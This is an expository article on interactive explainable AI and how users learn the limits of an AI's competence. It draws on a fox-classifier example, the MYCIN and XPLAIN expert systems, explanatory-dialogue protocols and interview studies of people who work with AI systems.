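# Interactive explanation of AI systems and how users find the limits of an AI's competence

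## What a competence envelope is and why one explanation does not show it

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the field that develops ways for people to understand what AI systems do. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues describe its general objective as a satisfying and useful understanding of a system's "capabilities and vulnerabilities". Researchers first worked on this problem in the 1970s and 1980s with expert systems, which reasoned from rules that people had written. They returned to it when machine learning produced systems whose reasoning could not be read from a list of rules. Most methods now give a one-shot explanation, a fixed account that the user cannot question further. An interactive explanation lets the user steer what the system explains, by asking questions, changing inputs or running tests. The difference matters most to users who need to know when the system fails.

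Suppose a wildlife survey uses an image classifier to find the trail camera pictures that have a fox in them. The classifier labels one daytime picture "fox", and software then lays a heat map over the picture, with the ears and tail in red. The heat map is a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes one way to compute the scores, by covering each region of the picture in turn and recording how the output changes. A region gets a high score if covering it changes the output a lot.

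The user now knows that the classifier relied on the ears and tail in this picture, which is reassuring because a person would look there too. The next picture is a grey, grainy one taken by another camera at two in the morning. The first heat map doesn't help the user predict whether the classifier will label this one correctly.

A second heat map would not show the competence envelope either. The method scores whatever parts of the picture influenced the output, whether the output is right or wrong, so a mistaken "fox" also gets a heat map, perhaps with two red patches on a bush. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) counts this among misleading explanations, in which the model gives a confident wrong output, the software supplies a rationale for it, and the user may accept both. A user who sees that the patches lie on a bush has caught one error but still does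 not know whether the model will be right about the next picture.

A heat map is a local explanation, meaning that it explains one output. A counterfactual is usually local too. It is a changed version of the input that shows what would have altered the output, such as the same picture without the tail, which the classifier labels "no fox". A global explanation describes how the system behaves in general. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), written for DARPA, the US defence research agency, reviewed experiments on explanation and found that most gave participants only local explanations. The participants had to work out the rest by self-explanation, their own effort to make sense of the system. The review adds that enough local explanations presumably lead in time to a clearer mental model, a person's working picture of how the system behaves and when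 it fails. But a user could study a hundred heat maps of daytime pictures, learn how the classifier finds foxes by day, and still not know what it does at night.

### Where the term comes from

A system's competence envelope is the range of inputs and conditions within which it performs acceptably. Its boundary conditions are the edge of that range, where performance stops being acceptable. Mueller and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably in their 2021 paper, and trace the idea to a 2011 article by Shane Mueller and Gary Klein on the mental models that people form of intelligent software tools. Mueller and Klein wanted users to learn by trying a tool and watching it succeed and fail, and above all to learn its boundary conditions.

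In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues hypothesized that a user will rely on an AI system appropriately if the user has been able to explore the system's competence envelope. A revised version of the paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), describes this exploration as experiencing how, when and why the AI fails. Appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments by Raees and Papangelis (2026), distinguishes two kinds of inappropriate reliance, over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Both versions of the Hoffman paper present the link between exploration and reliance as a hypothesis, and much of the later experimental work in effect tests it.

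### The envelope and the decision boundary

Write f(x) for the system's output on a case x, y for the right answer, and t for the error rate that the user will tolerate. The competence envelope is then the set

E = { x : P(f(x) ≠ y) < t }

A classifier is either right or wrong on a single picture, so the probability only makes sense if x describes a kind of case, such as "night picture, infrared camera", and P is taken over all the cases that fit the description. The tolerance t depends on the task and on what the user could do without the system. Someone who sorts the pictures correctly 80% of the time has good reason to set t at 0.2, because they do better alone wherever the classifier errs more often than that. A failure region is a describable group of inputs on which the system is wrong unusually often. It has to be describable because a user can act on a description like "at night"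 but can do little with a list of scattered pictures.

Many explanations concern the decision boundary, which is different from the competence envelope. The decision boundary separates inputs that receive different outputs, whether or not those outputs are right. If removing the tail from a picture changes a classifier's output from "fox" to "no fox", the boundary lies somewhere between the two pictures. Anyone who can run the classifier can locate the boundary by changing inputs and watching the output, without knowing the right answers.

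The envelope cannot be found from the classifier's outputs and explanations alone. Suppose the survey decides to count only red foxes but leaves the classifier unchanged. The right answer for a grey fox is now "no fox", so the classifier is wrong on every grey fox that it labels "fox", and its envelope has shrunk. Its outputs, decision boundary, heat maps and counterfactuals are the same as before. Since the same outputs are compatible with different envelopes, somebody has to supply the right answers, whether from a labelled test set, later events or the user's own knowledge. Models also produce confident errors, as Bove and colleagues point out, so the user cannot assume that errors gather along the decision boundary, where the output is a close call.

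Right answers for a sample of cases may still not be enough. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove this with two models that are identical except that one gives weight to an extra feature, which is zero in every case of the test sample. The models produce the same outputs throughout the sample, so they have the same accuracy and the same value for any other statistic computed from the inputs, outputs and right answers. When the feature is present, one model's outputs flip and its accuracy drops. For example, if the feature is infrared light and all the test pictures were taken in daytime, no score on those pictures will distinguish the sound classifier from the unsound one.

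Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that an examiner has to look inside the model, but their proof concerns a fixed sample. A user who can give the classifier an infrared picture is testing it outside that sample, and can see the error directly if they know what the picture shows. This is a good reason to let users choose their own inputs, although the user must first think of trying infrared.

Shakhovska and colleagues use the term "competence envelope" differently, to mean the range of operating conditions, such as drifting data or failing hardware, within which both explanations and predictions must be reliable. Engineers also use the term "operational envelope". *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) defines this as a specification that includes the intended users, the expected inputs and the adversarial conditions, and treats a claim of reliability as meaningless without it.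 The competence envelope, where a system actually works, may be smaller than the operational envelope, where people intend to use it. The same paper also requires a definition of failure. For the fox classifier, failure can be defined as a mismatch with the right answer, but for a system that writes a report, someone must first decide what counts as wrong.

### What it is worth to know the envelope

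Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 pictures, and all 100 errors fall among the 150 night pictures. It makes no mistakes on the day pictures but is right on only 50 of the night pictures. The person who works with it is right 80% of the time on both day and night pictures.

| What the person does | Right answers in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Ignores the AI and decides every case alone | 800 |
| Overrides the AI on 150 random cases | 885 |
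| Always follows the AI | 900 |
| Overrides the AI on the 150 night images | 970 |

When the person overrides the classifier on the 150 night images, they get 120 right where the classifier gets 50, and this gain of 70 raises accuracy from 90% to 97%. If they override it on 150 random images instead, they still get 120 right, but the classifier would have got about 135, and this loss of 15 lowers accuracy from 90% to 88.5%. The person is equally skilled and overrides equally often in both cases, so the difference comes from knowing which images to override the classifier on.

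Someone who could spot each error individually would override only the 100 pictures the classifier got wrong and reach 98%, if the person is also 80% accurate on those pictures. Knowing only that "it fails at night" therefore achieves 70 of the 80 possible additional right answers. It also leads the person to overrule the classifier on the 50 night images it had right, which would count as under-reliance if each case were judged separately. But someone who has only the time of day to go by still does better by overruling the classifier on all the night images.

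Learning about failures can also do harm, as the table shows. A user who sees a few night-time errors and decides that the classifier is no good will override it everywhere and end at 80%, ten points below a user who never heard of the errors. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) found a similar effect in *To Err Is AI!*. They gave users a debugging exercise meant to help them judge how well an AI system performs, both on single cases and overall. The exercise improved neither the users' estimates nor how appropriately they relied on the system. Users who met the system's weaknesses early in the exercise underestimated it and relied on it less. This is evidence against the idea that any exposure to failure helps, but it leaves open whether people do better once they learn where the failures stop.

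### How to tell whether an explanation worked

Experimenters commonly test a user's understanding by showing them new cases and asking them to predict the AI's output. Hoffman and colleagues recommend also asking for people's confidence and reasons, and they warn that the experimenter needs a clear rationale for the choice of cases. With the fox pictures, this choice affects how much the test distinguishes between two people with different understandings of the classifier. Suppose the test gives the right answer for each picture and asks for the classifier's label. A person who thinks the classifier never errs will predict the right answer every time and score 90% on the full thousand. A person who knows about the night images will predict the wrong label for those and score 95%. The gap is small because most of the pictures are easy for the classifier. On night images alone, the scores are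 33% and 67%, while on daytime images alone both people score 100%.

If the test withholds the right answers, it measures whether users can predict the classifier's outputs but not whether they can tell which outputs are wrong. A user who understands the decision boundary well but the envelope poorly may correctly predict that the classifier will label a dim shape "fox" and wrongly believe that the shape is a fox.

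The other common test is the accuracy of the person and the AI together. Mueller and colleagues, in the DARPA review, call an improvement in this joint accuracy perhaps the clearest sign that an explanation is effective. The joint score should be compared with that of a person who always follows the AI. If a classifier is 90% accurate, someone who scores 80% alone can gain ten points by following it every time, without understanding it. Raees and Papangelis make the same objection to experiments with highly accurate systems, where compliance looks like good reliance. Even a joint score above this baseline does not guarantee a good mental model. Hoffman and colleagues cite a simulated industrial plant that people could control well while their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect. So it makes sense to run both tests, with cases from inside and outside the envelope.

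Many studies instead ask users whether they found the explanation satisfying. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand, and built a rating scale for it. To test the scale, they had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones, which were sparse and partly false, averaged 30.00. With eight raters, the difference was only marginally significant. Even if the difference is real, it shows only that people can recognise a better explanation, because the study did not ask them to predict when a cruise control would fail.

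A feeling of understanding is a poor guide to the limits of an AI's competence. *Measures for explainable AI* acknowledges that people may report satisfaction when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. Mueller and colleagues warn in the 2021 paper that more explanatory material may raise trust without improving understanding or performance. They connect this with the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. The owner of the fox classifier could find the daytime heat map clear, detailed and useful, and still make 100 errors at night by relying on the classifier.

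### Trust as a continuing exploration

Another problem with trust ratings is that experimenters usually collect them only once, at the end. Hoffman and colleagues argue that trusting an AI system "will always be exploratory", and that no single stable level of trust is the right goal. People trust a system for some tasks and mistrust it for others, and both attitudes can be justified. For example, a good explanation might give a wary user reason to trust the system. If the system then makes a mistake that no human would make, the user might start doubting every output, including the good ones. More explanations and trials may bring the user's trust back in line with the system's actual performance. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend measuring trust repeatedly during an experiment.

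Like the user, the system can change. Mueller and colleagues write that explanation is never a "one-off", especially for AI that keeps learning or works in shifting conditions, because users will need to ask again what has changed. Suppose the survey buys better infrared cameras and the classifier now gets 140 of the 150 night images right. A user who keeps overriding it at night loses 20 right answers in every thousand images, and will not find out without testing the night images again.

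## Expert systems that took follow-up questions, and rules for explanatory dialogue

Researchers at Stanford developed the expert system MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. It asked about the patient and the bacteria in the patient's samples, worked out which organism was probably responsible, and recommended drugs. Its medical knowledge consisted of rules from experts. Under Rule 009, for instance, if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is strong evidence, with a certainty of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

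MYCIN reasoned backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could conclude an identity and checked their conditions. If it could not yet tell whether a condition held, it made that condition a new goal and tried to settle it by using other rules or asking the doctor. Each question was therefore asked to check a rule, and a doctor who wanted to know the reason for a question could type WHY.

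### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example in which MYCIN prompts a doctor to enter whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and lists what it has established so far: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, Rule 037 gives strong evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. Typing WHY again brings up the next step in the chain, which is that Rule 003 uses the category to determine the organism's identity.

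HOW works in the other direction. When the doctor asks how the program knows about the organism's use of oxygen, it cites Rule 027 and the certainties the rule produced. When the doctor asks how it knows the organism is gram-negative, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands both used the history tree, a record that the program built during the consultation. Each node held a goal, the rules tried for it, and whether each rule had succeeded or why it had failed. WHY moved up the tree, and HOW moved down it. To print a rule in English, the program filled in templates for the 60 basic functions that made up all the rules. The developers therefore did not have to write an explanation for each new rule, and the explanation always matched the rule the program used.

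Because the tree also recorded failures, MYCIN could explain why it had not reached a conclusion. In another example, the doctor asks why it ruled out streptococcus. The program gives one rule that could have concluded streptococcus, and when the doctor asks about that rule, it answers that the rule requires a round organism. A further question establishes that this organism is a rod. The explanation resembles a counterfactual because it shows what would have had to be different for the rule to apply. A specialist might also notice that the program had only one rule for concluding streptococcus and wonder what cases that rule misses. But the specialist would need their own medical knowledge to work that out, because the tree records how MYCIN reached its answer and contains no evidence about whether the rules are right.

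Doctors could also type questions in ordinary English. MYCIN matched them against about 50 patterns, using a dictionary of about 1,400 words. This was workable because the subject has a small technical vocabulary. But MYCIN did not keep track of the conversation, so the doctor had to name the organism or culture in every question.

### Why the traces suited programmers better than doctors

MYCIN's WHY command began as a debugging tool. The system's developers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that Edward Shortliffe first added a command to display the current rule in LISP, the programming language they used. The team then realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify MYCIN's question to a doctor. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added HOW.

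MYCIN's trace showed which rule had produced a question, which is what a programmer wants to know when the program asks something odd. A doctor is more likely to wonder whether the rule makes medical sense. MYCIN could not explain this because its rules left out what the developers called support knowledge, the mechanisms that explain why a conclusion follows from its conditions. In the team's later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations were the most important requirement for a consultation program.

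Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, adds that traces of this kind follow the layout of the knowledge base, are repetitive, and give minute detail when the user wants an overview. Like the heat map of a single fox picture, a trace is also a local explanation. It covers one case, and the reader has to work out which of its details matter in general. A programmer who knows the rules can do this, but a typical user would need to see them too.

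The Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from MIT, shows how unhelpful a trace could be. It recommended doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous in excess. Some patients are unusually sensitive to it. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) reproduces the program's trace for a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition. The trace shows that the program added myxedema to one list, removed it from another, and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of this is record-keeping. The doctor has to guess from the 0.67 that the program will lower the dose, and the trace gives no medical reason for lowering it.

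In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the advisor and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some questions concerned method, such as how the program calculated a target that seemed low. Others asked for a justification. When one user wanted to know why the program recommended a temporary reduction, Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. Users were also unsure about terms, and one could not tell whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but steady. The program's explanation routines could handle the questions about method but could not justify its actions. Swartout did not formally analyze the recordings, so he did not establish how common each kind of question was.

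### XPLAIN and the reasons behind the program

The advisor lacked medical reasons because it could work without them. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. The programmer knew why high calcium called for a smaller dose, but wrote down only the instruction. Swartout's XPLAIN used a second program, an automatic programmer, to write the advisor's code and record how it did so.

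The automatic programmer worked from a model of cause and effect in the heart and a set of general principles of treatment. The principle for anticipating drug toxicity has three parts:

- The goal is to anticipate toxicity.
- The rationale is a pattern to look for in the causal model: a finding that causes a dangerous change which the drug can also cause.
- The method is to reduce the dose if the patient has the finding, and to maintain it otherwise.

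The automatic programmer searched the causal model for matches. Low potassium and high calcium both fit the pattern because each can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous heart rhythm that too much digitalis can also cause. For each match, the automatic programmer filled in the blanks to get a more specific instruction, such as reducing the dose of digitalis if potassium is low. It then broke this instruction down until it reached basic operations, and stored the whole tree of goals.

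When the finished advisor asks for the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why", XPLAIN finds the principle behind the question and puts it into English. The doctor reads that low potassium and excess digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over its pacemaking, which may cause fibrillation, and that the program therefore lowers the dose when potassium is low. If the doctor next asks why the program asked for the calcium level, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that refers back to potassium.

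Swartout hoped that explanations would also help users notice when they were pushing a system beyond its expertise. XPLAIN made this possible in some cases. When asked how it anticipates toxicity, it states the principle and lists the findings it considers, which are high calcium and low potassium. If a patient has low blood oxygen, which the old advisor treated as a risk, a doctor who knows that oxygen matters can see that the new advisor makes no allowance for it. A mistake in the causal model is harder to find, because XPLAIN will write it into the advisor and then use the same false link to justify it.

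William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, made a related proposal in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. He wanted to make the structure, strategy and supporting reasons behind MYCIN's rules explicit, so that people could understand and modify the system more easily. Both approaches require someone to write the knowledge down. A model that learns from examples has no such record, so systems that answer questions about these models, such as TalkToModel, have to produce their answers in other ways.

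### Moore and Swartout's reactive explanation

A doctor who did not follow an explanation from one of these systems usually had no way to get a different one. The system had no record of why it had put the text together as it did, so it could not identify which part had failed. Johanna Moore and Swartout tackled this problem in their work on the Explainable Expert System, a successor to XPLAIN. *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) describes an approach in which the system plans its explanation, keeps the plan, and consults it when the user responds.

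Suppose such a system has to explain to a doctor why it recommends less digitalis for a patient with low potassium. Its goal is for the doctor to understand the reduction. It has several strategies, such as describing the chain of causes or comparing low potassium with something familiar. Each strategy has preconditions. For example, a comparison with high calcium makes sense only if the doctor already understands the effect of calcium. The system assumes the doctor does, chooses the comparison, and writes that low potassium has the same effect as high calcium. It stores the goal, the strategy and the assumption along with the text.

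The doctor replies, "I don't understand." The reply alone doesn't identify the problem, but the stored plan shows that the last passage was meant to explain the reduction through a comparison that relied on an unconfirmed assumption. The system can drop that assumption and explain the reduction by describing the chain of causes instead. If that fails too, the plan will show both attempts, and the system should not repeat either.

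The plan also helps with ambiguous questions. MYCIN's developers found that a simple question could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before. If the system has just recommended a lower dose because potassium is low, "why?" could be a question about the effect of potassium or about the need to lower the dose at all. MYCIN gave WHY a fixed meaning and restated the question so that the doctor could see how the system had interpreted it. Moore and Swartout's system searches the plan for what the user is probably asking about. In *Pointing* (1990), they let the user point to the puzzling part of the text, which works because the system has recorded each part's purpose. Alison Cawsey's *Generating Interactive Explanations* describes a system that lets users interrupt an explanation, deals with the interruption, and then resumes.

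Another solution is to model what the user knows in enough detail to get the explanation right the first time. Gilbert doubts this is practical, because a typical session gives the system enough information to distinguish only a few crude types of user. In everyday conversation, people often assume the listener knows enough and explain further only if asked. A system can safely do the same if it can repair an explanation that fails.

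Repair makes a system's reasoning easier to follow but no more reliable. If the causal model is wrong about potassium, a second strategy gives the doctor a clearer account of the same mistake. Repair also depends on the user asking. Gilbert argues that people mostly want an explanation when something surprises them, so a wrong recommendation that looks normal may never prompt a question. Gilbert's classification of the answers an advisory system could give includes answers about the system's capability, as well as the justification and rationale that MYCIN's commands provided. Capability answers bear most directly on the competence envelope, but most expert systems of the time did not support them.

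### Explanation as conversation

Researchers returned to dialogue when they began to explain machine-learned systems. Tim Miller's 2019 review of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, describes explanation as both a cognitive and a social process. In the cognitive process, the explainer identifies the causes of an event and selects a few as the explanation. In the social process, the explainer conveys this knowledge to another person, generally through interaction, until that person has enough information to understand the causes. Madumal, Miller and colleagues criticize most work on explainable AI for neglecting the social process and relying on researchers' intuitions about what a good explanation is (*A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2019).

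The philosopher Douglas Walton had already proposed rules for explanation as a social process. *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine* (Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues, 2024) summarises his model. The dialogue starts when someone encounters an anomaly, something that does not fit what they know, and believes another person understands it. In the opening stage, the two agree on their roles and on what they both already understand. In the middle stage, the explainer answers, and the questioner accepts the answer or asks for more. In the closing stage, they judge whether the explanation has succeeded.

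Walton added a separate kind of dialogue, the examination, to test whether the questioner has understood. For example, a doctor may say "I see" after hearing about potassium and digitalis. An examiner can check whether the doctor understands by asking them to predict what the program would recommend for a patient with normal potassium and high calcium.

### A protocol from real transcripts

Madumal and colleagues considered Walton's model too idealised and wanted one that reflected how people actually explain things. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from 20 transcripts.

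| Source | Dialogues |
|---|---|
| Journalists' interviews | 118 |
| Chatbot conversations in which the chatbot explains | 68 |
| Chatbot conversations in which the person explains | 17 |
| Question-and-answer sessions on Reddit | 50 |
| Supreme Court transcripts | 145 |

They used grounded theory, in which researchers build a theory from the data instead of testing one they already hold. They labeled each piece of text by hand as, for example, a "why question", "explanation" or "counter argument", grouped related labels, and derived a model from the order in which the labels occurred. People often switched from explanation to argument and back, so the model has two parts, with argument embedded in explanation.

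| Part | How it begins | Moves within it | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A question or an explanation | Explain, affirm, explain further, return a question | An explanation or an affirmation |
| Argument | A challenge to an explanation | Affirm the argument, counter it, explain further | An affirmation or a counter-argument |

Each part is a dialogue game G = (Θ, R, T, CF). Θ is the set of permitted moves, R the rules for combining them, T the rules for ending the dialogue, and CF the rules for what speakers commit themselves to. Madumal and colleagues leave CF undefined because they could not observe commitments in the transcripts. Under R, for example, the explainer must respond to an opening question by either giving an explanation or asking for clarification. An argument can begin once there is an explanation to dispute, and when it ends the speakers return to the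 explanation. A question on a new topic starts a new dialogue.

To test the protocol, Madumal and colleagues had people play *Ticket to Ride*, a computer game in which players compete to build railway routes. A software agent tracked the opponent's eye movements, predicted their plans, and advised the player through a chat window. In one exchange, the agent explains that the opponent is looking at the route from Duluth to Omaha and will try to extend it to Kansas City. The player asks in return whether the opponent is going to Pittsburgh. The agent explains further that the opponent has repeatedly looked at a path from Pittsburgh to Houston. The player then begins an argument by saying that the opponent is going to El Paso instead. The agent affirms the argument, reporting that the opponent is now looking at El Paso, and the dialogue ends.

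Every move in this exchange follows the protocol's rules, but the exchange does not establish where the opponent was going. The player may have caught an error, or the agent may have conceded too readily, and the rules allow either. Even if it was an error, the player does not know how often or under what conditions the agent makes such errors.

The study produced 101 dialogues with 14 players, and 96 of them followed the protocol. In the other five, moves overlapped in ways the rules did not allow, such as when a player asked a follow-up question and then began an argument before getting an answer. A hidden human operator wrote the agent's messages and followed the protocol, so the result shows only that players rarely broke the rules when their partner kept to them. The researchers did not measure whether the players understood the agent's predictions any better.

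They also left out Walton's examination. In their model, the questioner's affirmation replaces it, and a dialogue can even end on an explanation with no response. This matches the transcripts, in which most types of dialogue usually ended with an explanation. But what people normally do in conversation may not be enough for someone who needs to know when a system fails, because journalists and judges can end a conversation without having to predict what the other person will say next time.

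### Explanations that both parties build

In Walton's model and the Madumal protocol, one party gives an explanation and the other receives it. Gilbert argued in 1989 that the roles are often less clear, and gave an abstract example that fits the digitalis case. Suppose a pharmacist tells a doctor to give less digitalis because the patient's potassium is low. The doctor already knew that the potassium was low but not that this affects sensitivity to the drug. The doctor works this out and replies, "Oh yes, because low potassium makes the heart more sensitive." An observer could not easily tell who had explained the lower dose to whom. The pharmacist has also learned that the doctor did not know about the sensitivity.

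Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have since developed this idea under the name co-construction. They argue that the two parties settle what needs explaining as they talk. For example, an AI system might suggest an unusual training course to a job seeker, who may want the reasons for the suggestion, grounds for rejecting it, or advice on what to do next, and may not know which until the conversation has started. Their needs can also change as they learn more.

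An explainer keeps such a conversation on course by monitoring, which means watching for signs of understanding or confusion, and scaffolding, which means giving temporary help suited to what the other person can do so far. The explainer decides what to say next by comparing G(t), what they want the person to understand at time t, with M(t), their estimate of what the person understands. G(t) can change as the person's needs become clearer. The explainer bases M(t) on nods, questions and actions because they can't observe understanding directly. Moore and Swartout's system did a simple version of this when it took "I don't understand" as evidence against an assumption in its plan.

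Researchers still know little about which signals an explainer should watch for, or how a system should act on them. Co-construction also doesn't ensure that the conversation will cover the system's failures, because one of the parties has to think of raising them. The job seeker might get a clear and helpful account of the course without asking how good the system's suggestions are for people with unusual careers.

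### Whether doctors want to understand or to check

Bodlović and colleagues argue that a doctor who questions a diagnostic AI typically wants a justification for the diagnosis, so explanatory dialogue is the wrong model. In their example, a 32-year-old woman with cerebral palsy has dark urine, a high fever and a dry cough. The doctor asks the AI what explains the symptoms, and it answers that the patient has autoimmune hemolytic anemia associated with a respiratory infection. In this type of anemia, the body destroys its own red blood cells.

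So far this is a request for an explanation. But the doctor then asks, "What about acute leukemia?", since leukemia could also explain the urine, fever and cough. The AI replies that anemia is the better explanation. When the doctor asks why, it says that leukemia would not account for the absence of blasts (immature blood cells) or the presence of an antibody that reacts with all the red cells tested. The symptoms that the diagnosis first explained are now evidence for it, and the exchange has become an argument about whether the diagnosis is right.

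Bodlović and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that understanding is not the doctor's main aim. First, on the philosophical account they use, understanding a diagnosis includes being able to reason correctly about similar cases, but the doctor is treating this particular woman. Learning what her diagnosis would be if she had once been a drug addict would not help, since she never was. Second, understanding does not guarantee truth. Some philosophers hold that a false theory can provide understanding, and a false diagnosis might likewise make sense of real symptoms.

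They qualify both points. Similar cases can matter, because a doctor who cannot tell how the diagnosis would change for a 62-year-old, or for a patient without a fever, may be unable to judge the evidence about this patient. They also consider an AI that diagnoses this woman correctly but would be wrong for any other set of symptoms. Its success is luck, so in one sense the diagnosis is not justified, but the doctor might not care as long as it is correct. They conclude that the ultimate aim is an accurate diagnosis, and that understanding and justification are welcome to the extent that they serve it.

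The lucky AI's competence envelope contains only one set of symptoms, which becomes a problem when the doctor has a second patient. The doctor has just seen the AI succeed on that set and defend its answer with good medical reasons, and will probably be more inclined to follow it next time, when it will be wrong. The objection is therefore most convincing for a single decision and less convincing when a doctor uses the same system every day. That doctor needs reasoning about similar cases, which Bodlović and colleagues treat as secondary, to know when to rely on the system.

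Follow-up questions can also help a user judge a single decision. Walton assumes in his model that the explainer understands the matter, but an AI outside its competence envelope does not. A doctor who only tries to understand the AI's answer may therefore end up understanding a wrong diagnosis well. By asking about leukemia, the doctor brings in outside medical knowledge and can check the AI's reply against the blood test.

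The evidence does not show which kind of dialogue doctors prefer. Bodlović and colleagues make a conceptual argument with an example from a medical exam, but present no data from doctors at work. The users in Swartout's informal trials asked for justifications, but also asked how the program worked and what its questions meant. The two models are also more similar than the objection suggests. The Madumal protocol already allows for argument within an explanation, and the exchange about leukemia fits it well because the doctor asks a question, gets an explanation, challenges it, and hears a counter-argument. Even a successful challenge concerns only one patient. To learn where the AI fails, the doctor would have to question it about many patients whose diagnoses the doctor already knows, and notice which kinds of patient it gets wrong.

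## What people who work with AI systems asked for

Physicians surveyed by MYCIN's developers ranked good explanations above every other requirement for a consultation program, but this ranking doesn't show what a good explanation would contain. In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) asked people who already worked with AI systems this question. DARPA funded the study under its Explainable AI programme, where people commonly assumed that all users need explanations.

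The researchers interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, such as command-and-control systems, spam filters and tools for intelligence analysis. The interviews lasted 15 to 50 minutes and averaged 23. The interviewer worked from seven prepared questions, including how someone had explained the AI to participants, what they needed to know about it to do their job properly, and when more knowledge would have helped. Whenever a participant mentioned a particular experience, the interviewer asked for details.

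### Poking around, edge cases and engineers

Only three of the 18 participants said outright that they wanted explanations of how the AI works, and several said they did not need to know. This surprised the researchers, who had expected everyone to ask for more and better explanations. All the participants wanted knowledge of some kind, but they had little faith in the explanations that came with the systems. One analyst had seen superficial explanations that only listed the variables and technical ones that went "way down into the weeds".

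This analyst preferred to "poke around", changing one input and then another to see what happened to the output. The analyst sometimes also worked out the answer by hand and compared it with the system's, which could reveal errors. Changing inputs could only locate the decision boundary.

Participants also wanted to see edge cases, which one described as cases where the system is "reaching the limits of its data". Another recalled that companies promoted their AI but did not want to discuss its limitations, and that users often ended up testing it themselves on a wider range of situations in simulated exercises. Trainers especially need such cases because they must teach others how a system fails and how to sense that it is about to fail. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of machine translation, where someone who knows that idioms cause errors can anticipate those errors.

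At least eleven participants wanted to know about the data or see how the system responded in more scenarios. Fewer wanted to see its inner workings. One asked how well the training data matched "what you are analyzing today". The owner of the fox classifier could ask how many of its training pictures came from infrared cameras. If none did, the owner would have reason to distrust its results on night pictures before seeing a mistake, though only a test would show how bad the problem was.

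When the written material didn't help, participants asked other people. The analyst sat next to a developer instead of dealing with the salespeople, asked basic questions and worked through examples. Others found help through professional networks. A developer can answer questions that nobody anticipated and may know about failures that the manual doesn't mention, but the analyst admitted that such access is often unrealistic.

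Hoffman and colleagues turned the answers into a Stakeholder Playbook, which lists what people in nine groups of roles want to have explained, whom or what they need access to, and what developers should be careful about. Lawyers, buyers, programme managers and policymakers want to know the system's "bounding conditions". Trainers want a large collection of edge cases. Neither is in the entry for end-users, although it includes the ability to poke around and displays that show whether the data might be inadequate. The entry's cautions for developers include that end-users sometimes do not care how the system works.

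### How much the interviews can show

Sixteen of the 18 participants were men, all had postgraduate degrees, and many had worked for the military or the government. The researchers recruited them through their own professional contacts. These participants were probably more willing and able to investigate a system than a loan officer with a queue of applicants would be. Only four described themselves as end-users, and that was not their main role at the time. Participants also spoke more often about what other people needed to understand than about their own needs, so part of the evidence is second-hand.

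The reported numbers are approximate. The paper states that eleven participants saw a need to drill down into technical details but lists ten, and it attributes one answer to a nineteenth participant. It gives no count for those who liked to poke around. The consent form had described AI systems as "black boxes" and mentioned trust, so it is less informative that almost everyone brought up trust.

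A more basic limit is that the interviews recorded what participants wanted and did not measure their performance. Nobody checked whether those who explored a system could predict its errors better than those who read the manual. Some may have explored only because the manual was poor. Hoffman and colleagues cite two studies with similar findings, one based on interviews with 20 designers and the other on a focus group of 12 professionals, but these also recorded what people said they needed. Training studies by Hoffman's team test more directly whether learning about failures helps.

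### "Spoon feeding" and self-explanation

Hoffman and colleagues use the interviews to criticise what they call the "spoon feeding" model of explanation. It has four steps:

1. The system generates an explanation.
2. The user receives it.
3. The user understands it.
4. Performance improves.

The trouble lies between the third step and the fourth. The owner of the fox classifier can understand a heat map and still make the same mistakes at night. To do better, the owner has to reason further, for example by asking what a classifier that relies on ears and tails does when a picture is too dark to show them. The owner might then test it on a dark picture. This is self-explanation, and Hoffman and colleagues argue that people do it however good the explanation they receive. They want developers to support it with examples, contrasts and chances to experiment.

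Their critique draws on research in education as well as the interviews. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which explaining material to oneself or to someone else was an important way to learn. But self-explanation can also mislead people. A user who has seen the classifier succeed only in daytime may conclude that it recognises foxes in any light, and more daytime successes will strengthen that mistaken belief.

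### The Self-Explanation Scorecard

Klein, Hoffman and Mueller (2021), in *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems*, proposed a way to judge how much a system helps users with this effort. Mueller and colleagues present a version with eight levels, which the table applies to the fox classifier.

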